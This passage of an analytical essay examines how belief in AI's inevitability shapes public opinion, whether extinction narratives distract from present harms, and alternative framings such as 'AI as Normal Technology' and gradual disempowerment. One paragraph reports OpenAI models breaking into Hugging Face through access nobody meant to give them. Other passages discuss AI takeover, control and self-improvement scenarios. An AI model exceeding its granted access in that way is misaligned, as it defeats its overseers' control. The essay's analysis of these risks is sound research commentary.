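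People may adjust again when the expected event happens. The psychologist Kristin Laurin tested this in the three field studies of *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). San Franciscans surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect viewed it more favourably than those surveyed just before. Americans' attitudes to Donald Trump's presidency improved within three days of his inauguration in 2017, even among people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) describes her study of smokers in Ontario. After a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, they remembered smoking less in those places before the ban than they had originally reported.

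The effect does not appear every time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, but the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

Near-certainty can have the opposite effect from certainty. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told some of 76 students that their government would definitely lower city speed limits, and others that it probably would if officials voted for it. Students who thought the change was certain liked it more than a comparison group did, while those who thought it was only probable liked it less. In a second study, of 258 Americans, a ban on using phones while driving made people value phone use less if the ban was certain, but more if there was even a small chance that officials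 would reject it. The groups were small and several results only narrowly reached statistical significance, so the exact pattern needs more testing.

This seems to conflict with the tuition experiment, in which an 80 percent chance was enough to soften opposition. One possible explanation is that the later studies involved restrictions on people's freedom, which they may resist as long as they think they can avoid them. In that case, the claim that superintelligence is inevitable could make people more accepting only if they believe it completely. Telling them that it is almost inevitable, and that it will take away their jobs or control over their lives, might make them fight it harder.

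### Does calling AI inevitable have the same effect?

The experiments on elections and speed limits do not show how people react when AI itself seems inevitable. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, even after years of hearing that nobody can stop it, so there is little sign of widespread acceptance. But opposition might have been stronger if they had never heard that claim, so polls alone cannot measure its effect.

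Experiments with other messages show that support for AI regulation can shift. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. A message about inevitability might reduce support differently, by making regulation seem useless even to people who still think AI is harmful.

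People sometimes support AI that they do not trust. PsyPost's *The trust paradox of AI* describes a survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and colleagues in which fear of missing out and the belief that later versions would be more trustworthy helped to explain this support. Both reasons fit a story in which AI is coming anyway and will keep improving. People also tend to assume that things get better without anyone's help. In *The Improvement Default*, people who thought equality had recently improved were less likely to support policies to increase it, though this finding is a correlation and is not about AI.

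Some lawmakers have said that they cannot stop AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The study concludes that belief in inevitability made him think legislation could not slow or meaningfully shape AI. That conclusion is too strong, because Blumenthal still tried to regulate AI. In September 2023 he and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to hold a licence.

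### Do catastrophe stories distract from present harms?

Many critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The best test of this claim is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific: 3,000 Americans on 1 February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June.

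Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's were about AI's immediate harms and the third's were about AI's benefits. A fourth group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. They then asked all participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

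Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Compared with people who saw no headlines, their ratings were 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The table shows these comparisons.

| Judgement about immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
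|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the first increase in capability was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact came very close to significance and is the study's best evidence for the distraction theory, but it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. In every group in that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

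The study is strong evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job losses, but it did not test the effect of years of such coverage. The main ratings also let people express as much concern as they liked about every issue, whereas legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result leaves open whether catastrophe stories affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

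Other evidence about lawmakers is less direct. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the argument that talk of extinction distracts from current harms, because policymakers' attention to those harms stayed level or grew while they were also discussing extinction. This suggests that attention did not simply shift from one subject to the other, but current harms might have received more attention without the talk of extinction.

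News coverage also gave other risks more space than existential ones, at least until recently. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed news from 27 countries and found that social harms were covered most, followed by legal and rights-related ones. Existential risks came fifth of six, ahead only of environmental risks. The study predates the burst of coverage in September 2026, so the order may have changed.

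Catastrophe stories could also affect whom journalists trust. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of debate. He complains that reporters covering Coxon's resignation rarely asked where his claims came from and assumed that people who build AI must know best. Ball's examples are real but not a systematic sample of the coverage. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not refute his argument, because readers can worry about bias and still accept the industry's account of the future. Fisher and Severini cite research suggesting that people with little technical knowledge rely heavily on metaphors and cues from elites when they judge AI, which makes Ball's concern plausible.

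### Have people changed their lives?

Surveys and headlines would matter more if they changed what people study, how much they save or where they work. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who can picture self-driving trucks running day and night on his local motorway. His fear illustrates public anxiety well, but he has not changed jobs, and one person's worry can't show how many people have changed their plans.

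A change in behaviour can be hard to interpret. A student may give up on becoming a translator because agencies already use AI, or because she expects superintelligence before she graduates. Only the second reason depends on the singularity narrative, but enrolment figures look the same either way. Researchers could separate the two by randomly assigning students different expert forecasts and then tracking their choices.

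Normal long-term interest rates in the bond market are some indirect evidence that most savers are not preparing for an imminent transformation. Economists dispute that reading, and large changes in saving by a small group of believers might not show up in the rates.

Fear of extinction has led to little political action, according to Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to get the public involved in AI policy. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see where they fit into the story. Public concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote before the alarm of September 2026, which may have changed how people respond to warnings about extinction.

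The clearest evidence of changed behaviour comes from a laboratory game. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) used a version of Newcomb's problem, in which players take either two boxes or only the second. The first box contains a guaranteed reward, and the second contains a larger one only if a predictor expected the player to take it alone. The prediction has already been made, so taking both boxes always adds the guaranteed reward. Participants gave up that reward much more often when they thought an AI had predicted their choice than when the prediction was random. This may be sensible if the AI can predict people well, and philosophers still disagree about the right choice. The experiment shows that faith in AI's foresight can change people's choices about money, but it doesn't show that belief in a coming singularity changes how they plan their lives.

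## What other ways are there to describe AI progress?

The best-known alternative to the singularity narrative is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025 through the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed daily life over decades without a single turning point. They expect AI to become much more advanced but think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough.

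### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several steps between a laboratory result and a change in people's lives. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the technology's wider spread through society. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and a longer period of adaptation.

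| Step | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas. |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably. |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn new skills, and some uses are unsafe. |
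| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Economic statistics | Companies, laws and social norms have to change. |

Adaptation can take the longest. When factories first switched from steam to electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor, because they could arrange the factory to suit the work. That required new factories and new skills, and American industry took about forty years after the first power stations to get most of the benefit.

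Suppose a technology takes two years to invent, three to turn into a good product, five for people to learn and fifteen for institutions to adapt to. If AI made invention ten times faster, the whole process would shrink only from 25 years to about 23. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore expect both rapid progress in AI and slow change in society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they tell readers not to treat a disappointing model as evidence for the normal technology view, or a breakthrough as evidence against it.

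The calculation assumes that existing organisations have to adapt. A new company built around AI has no old procedures to change, and it can take customers from established companies that have them. This is easier in software or advertising than in medicine, where a new company still needs licences and patients' trust.

### Capability and power

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor address the worry that a single AI system could seize control even if AI spreads slowly through the economy. They distinguish capability, the capacity to do specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the environment, which depends on what people connect the system to. They point out that Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" combines the two. Proving a theorem takes only capability, but ordering materials or directing experiments also requires someone to give the system access.

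They expect companies to limit AI's power because unsupervised systems are bad for business, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive where necessary. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this prediction well, but the break-in at Hugging Face does not, because nobody had meant to give OpenAI's models that access. A system that is good enough at hacking can use that capability to gain power. Better isolation might have stopped those models, so the distinction between capability and power is still useful to engineers, but it does not guarantee that people can control a system no matter how capable it becomes. The guide's claim that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard" looks too confident after the events of July.

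Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could greatly surpass people at most tasks. They measure human ability with tools included, so better AI also raises the human side of the comparison. Narayanan thinks most tasks are unlike chess, where people are limited by computing speed, which a machine can supply. His slides also give the examples of writing and medical research. Writing has intrinsic limits, so extra computation may not help much. Medical researchers lack knowledge, which they often have to get from experiments.

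### Why AGI would not be a milestone

AI companies often treat AGI as the Manhattan Project treated the atomic bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bomb made a sensible goal because its explosion was unmistakable and it changed the world almost immediately. They say AGI would have no obvious moment of success, and its economic effects would come only as people and businesses adopted it.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three groups and find a problem with each. OpenAI's definition is based on economically valuable work, so whether a system meets it depends on the world as well as the machine. An AI system cannot replace a medical researcher, for example, if society does not let it run experiments on people. Other definitions require humanlike understanding, which researchers cannot easily observe. The most common kind uses test scores, which companies can raise without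 making a product more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only after seeing what it had done.

So an announcement of AGI should not change what a business or government does. Microsoft and OpenAI seem to have reached a similar conclusion when they replaced the AGI clause in their contract with fixed dates. *Why there is no AGI*, a newsletter essay about that change, quotes Altman calling AGI "not a super-useful term".

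Narayanan and Kapoor concede that recursive self-improvement might be possible and might cause sudden changes, and they want early warning of it. They add that AGI and self-improvement could each arrive without the other. Their argument therefore counts against AGI as a milestone, but there might still be a different one.

### Resilience and faster diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor advise businesses to test AI carefully on their own work before relying on it. They want governments to help people use AI productively and safely, and they oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI. In their view, China was at most a year behind the United States in AI models in 2025 but much further behind in cloud computing and workforce training. They argue that a lead of a few months in building models matters very little if the benefits take decades to spread.

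In his slides, Narayanan recommends investing in things that become more valuable as automation spreads, including training, open data and energy. For catastrophic risks, he and Kapoor favour *resilience*, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover. Resilience includes a free press and fair labour markets as well as technical defences. They oppose *nonproliferation*, or trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because it concentrates power and makes the shock more sudden if the technology spreads anyway.

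According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, this argument against regulation does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, job losses and environmental damage.

### How has the prediction held up in 2026?

Businesses have adopted AI about as fast as one would expect of a normal technology. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, though more than 60 percent do in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it every day.

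Occasional use of AI adds little to economic output. According to an earlier estimate in Narayanan's slides, 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If AI makes those hours 25 percent more productive, productivity across the economy rises by 0.1 to 0.9 percent.

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, noted in May that American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and radiologists' employment and wages were still rising, even though Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). These figures rule out mass unemployment so far, but they would not show whether some companies had quietly stopped hiring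 graduates.

The number of users is harder to reconcile with slow diffusion. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) announced 1.2 billion weekly users. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that access is not the same as diffusion. Their guide reported that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a November 2026 talk published by the newsletter How to Think About Technology, likewise describes AI adoption as so ordinary that it is boring.

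But the guide also cited ChatGPT's rise from 100 million to 200 million users in a year as evidence that growth slows once curious early users have signed up. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (October 2025) shows that the slowdown did not last. How deeply people use AI is a better argument for the normal view than how many use it.

AI has also solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In October, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that any method for solving 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, must take exponentially longer as the puzzle grows. Computer scientists had relied on it to argue that many other problems were hard. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Narayanan and Kapoor could classify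 this as invention, which they always expected to be fast. But it still shows that use can follow invention almost immediately in some fields, because mathematicians can use a correct proof as soon as they understand it.

Criminals who use AI to break into computers can also skip most of the steps, because they don't need to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. In CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the attacks it had seen were faster and cheaper than before but not novel, and that good security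 practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

That supports the case for resilience, but resilience has to spread too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites a count of the software flaws in Anthropic's public list, with 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Harm can therefore spread as fast as software does, which is faster than organisations put defences in place. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework allows for this, but their prediction that change will take decades is much more reliable for AI's benefits than for its dangers.

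Their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests has done badly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not necessarily against the donor's interests, so this does not strictly refute the prediction. But it does undermine their reason for it, that human persuaders were already close to the limit.

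### Is "normal" the right word?

Narayanan and Kapoor have given self-improvement more attention over time. In their 2025 guide, they said their framework would hold even if AI improved its own abilities, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as self-improvement. He argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, and hoped that people and AI would together achieve a "co-superintelligence".

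In November Kapoor and Narayanan joined Rishi Bommasani in announcing a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) lists measuring progress towards self-improvement as the first item on the lab's agenda. It groups people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. Some expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, while others want to preserve existing institutions. The three want to find the obstacles and remove those that do more harm than good.

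Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. If discovering a drug took four years and testing it took eight, instant discovery would shorten the process only from 12 years to eight. They would then ask how to test drugs faster without making them less safe. However, they cite *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of a view that often ignores such obstacles, which is unfair to Amodei because his forecast allows for them.

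They now write that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change", which few people would guess from the word "normal". Narayanan compares AI's scale to that of the Industrial Revolution, and he predicts in his slides that most human work will consist of instructing and controlling AI. Genewein and colleagues took the normal view to mean that AI's effects would be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. If researchers at Google DeepMind understood it that way, the name is misleading. The guide says that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have signalled a clear alternative to the superintelligence view.

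The name "normal technology" also suggests that AI resembles earlier inventions, a conclusion that slow change cannot support. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with them. Humans also spread across the world gradually, but their effect on other large animals was not normal.

Thompson points out that past technologies caused bubbles, monopolies, job losses, early safety disasters and arms races between attack and defence. If all of these count as normal, very little short of human extinction could prove the label "normal technology" wrong. Some critics of AI also reject the label, including the education writer Audrey Watters in her talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). The word "normal" is meant to calm fears of superintelligence, but it may also sound like advice to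 stop objecting to AI in schools.

The theory is more useful than its name because it identifies specific obstacles and gives researchers something to measure at each step. But the guide calls the theory's central claim "very weak", and people who expect a singularity could accept that benefits depend on deployment. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether AI itself will remove the obstacles.

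### AI as a cultural and social technology

In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* that large AI models are *cultural and social technologies*. They grouped these models with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use knowledge that others have gathered. A price, for example, summarises what many buyers and sellers know about a product, and a language model summarises a vast collection of text and images. On this view, a model is a little like a library, so it makes little sense to ask when one will become more intelligent than a person.

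This framing predicts conflicts over who owns the material, who controls the summaries and whether culture becomes more uniform. It also predicts new institutions, much as printing eventually led to newspapers and copyright law. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who expect AGI to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress behind.

The comparison works less well for AI that acts or makes discoveries. Libraries don't refute mathematical conjectures such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Farrell and his colleagues could reply that markets also produce information that no individual had, and that bureaucracies act. But a bureaucracy acts through people who can refuse an order or warn the public, while a team of AI agents may have no member that would do either. Training by trial and error also makes models less dependent on what people have already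 written.

### Jagged ability

AI can be very good at one task and poor at another that looks equally easy, a pattern often called *jagged* ability. In a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues found that GPT-4 raised the quality of the consultants' work by about 40 percent on tasks that suited it. On a task the researchers had designed to be beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. The consultants could not easily tell which kind of task they had.

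If ability stays jagged, no single date will mark the arrival of human-level AI. Systems will surpass people at some tasks years before matching them at others. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to feel the effects long before AI is humanlike in every respect. People will also have to keep checking AI's work, because a system that solves a hard problem may still fail at an easy one.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Researchers at Google built the exam from questions that at least one model had previously got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and slightly different versions of a question. Problems with visual perception caused 73 percent of the errors, and extra reasoning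 helped much less with images than with text.

Small error rates matter when a job has many steps. If a system gets each step right 97 percent of the time, makes independent errors and never corrects them, it will complete a 50-step job without a mistake only 22 percent of the time. A system that notices and fixes its own errors will do far better, so jagged performance doesn't necessarily prevent AI from finishing long tasks.

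This framing is limited because it describes AI at one moment and does not predict how fast the gaps will close. The exam's results suggest that many are closing quickly, since the best models now answer nearly all of a set of questions chosen to be hard for machines. A jagged system could also be dangerous. For example, a model that misreads clocks may still be excellent at hacking a bank.

### Intelligence spread across many systems

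The singularity story usually centres on one machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed replacing that machine with *comprehensive AI services*, many specialised systems that would each do a limited job, such as designing a chip or checking a contract. Some would help develop new services. Together they could do everything expected of a superintelligence without any one system having long-term goals of its own. Self-improvement would still happen, but it would be spread across an industry.

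Later researchers applied this idea to AI agents that can use tools and hire other agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered an AGI that emerges from a network of less capable agents with complementary skills. Testing each agent separately would not show what the network could do. Genewein and colleagues list large groups of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, along with bigger models, new methods and self-improvement.

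They also describe *cognitive industrialisation*, in which intellectual work becomes a cheap, standardised commodity. If the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold each year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. A small company could then afford research that only the largest laboratories can fund now. This could happen even if the best models stopped improving, although competition might push companies towards newer and more expensive systems.

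The distributed view predicts large markets in AI services, and failures caused by how systems interact, such as agents copying one another's mistakes. In his version, Drexler underestimated the appeal of general systems. A single language model can now translate, program and analyse contracts, and customers often prefer one agent that finishes a job to a dozen tools they must coordinate themselves. Spreading intelligence across many systems also doesn't rule out a sudden change, because a network could become much more capable once it gained one missing skill, such as reliable planning.

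### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that catastrophe could come without a single decisive event, with humanity losing control of its future through a long series of ordinary decisions. Companies would replace workers and managers with AI because it was cheaper. AI would produce more of the culture people consume, and governments would rely on it to run the state. Institutions that no longer needed people's work or cooperation would have less reason to serve them, even if no AI ever rebelled.

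The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed a related scenario in 2025. As Jedlička (2026) explains in *Why do we need social singularity?*, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken society in this scenario until a crisis brings it down. Although the scenario ends in collapse, the danger lies in the build-up of these lesser harms.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both accounts are still too deterministic. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but neglect feedback that would reduce it. For example, people who notice that they are losing their jobs or influence may strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to use the technology. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

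He also argues that expectations alone can cause a crisis, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. He uses the term *social singularity* for a social upheaval caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is approaching. Such an upheaval could happen even if no technological singularity ever occurs.

The public alarm of September 2026 supports Jedlička's point that people will not simply watch events unfold, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. A strike has little force if AI can do the strikers' work, so people may lose the means to resist as their reasons to resist grow. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is therefore most plausible if resistance comes late. The scenario's weakness is that there is no agreement on how much influence people must lose before they are disempowered, which makes the process hard to measure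 or to distinguish from ordinary delegation.

### In defence of thresholds

Governments cannot plan for everything at once, so they can use thresholds to decide when to act. If a law takes three years to write and enforce while effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will apply to systems with a thousand times the effective compute of the ones lawmakers studied. Agreeing in advance on what to do when AI reaches a particular level could save much of that time. A threshold can be useful even if AI doesn't change suddenly at that level, just as a voting age of 18 is useful even though people don't mature suddenly at 18.

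Some thresholds are also real, such as the one in a nuclear chain reaction, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. A reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons will almost certainly have died out after 1,000 generations if every 100 neutrons lead to 99 in the next generation, but it will have grown to about 21 million neutrons if every 100 lead to 101. A tiny change in the material can therefore determine whether there is an explosion. AI research could behave similarly if AI contributed enough to it for each improvement to speed up the next.

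An account of gradual progress based on surveys and economic statistics could miss a self-improvement loop, because the loop would start inside a few companies while most businesses still used AI for emails and productivity figures looked normal. Thompson reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic gives self-improvement a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2028. Even a 10 percent chance would be reason to watch for it.

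Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe the median outcome, the middle of the range they consider possible. Genewein and colleagues warn that a median may be a poor guide to decisions when progress could be exponential or faster. Most homeowners, for example, buy fire insurance even though their median forecast is that the house will not burn down.

These arguments support watching for particular thresholds, but not the stronger claim that one of them will divide history. AGI is a bad threshold to watch for because people disagree on how to recognise it. Better thresholds would be AI that completes a full cycle of AI research without people, or AI systems that could run their own power stations and chip factories. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept part of this case. Their guide describes plans for an early-warning system to detect when AI agents cross thresholds for major effects in different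 fields.

The framings can overlap, since AI could be jagged, spread across many systems and slow to change most workplaces, and still begin to improve itself quickly. The table lists what to expect over the next few years under each framing and what would count against it.

| Framing | Expectation for the next few years | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint framing | AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates sharply and one threshold matters more than the rest. | AI does most AI research, but progress does not speed up much. |
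| Normal technology | Models improve quickly, while productivity, jobs and institutions change slowly. | Most existing companies reorganise around AI, and productivity jumps within a few years. |
| Cultural and social technology | People fight over who owns and controls information, and create new institutions to manage it. | AI makes more and more discoveries with little human material or direction. |
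| Jagged ability | AI makes great discoveries and simple mistakes, so people keep checking its work. | AI becomes as reliable as skilled people at nearly every task. |
| Distributed intelligence | Teams of agents and markets in AI services grow, and some failures come from their interactions. | One general system does better than any combination of specialised ones. |
| Gradual disempowerment | People hand over more decisions and lose influence without any single dramatic event. | People regularly take decisions back from AI when they dislike the results. |
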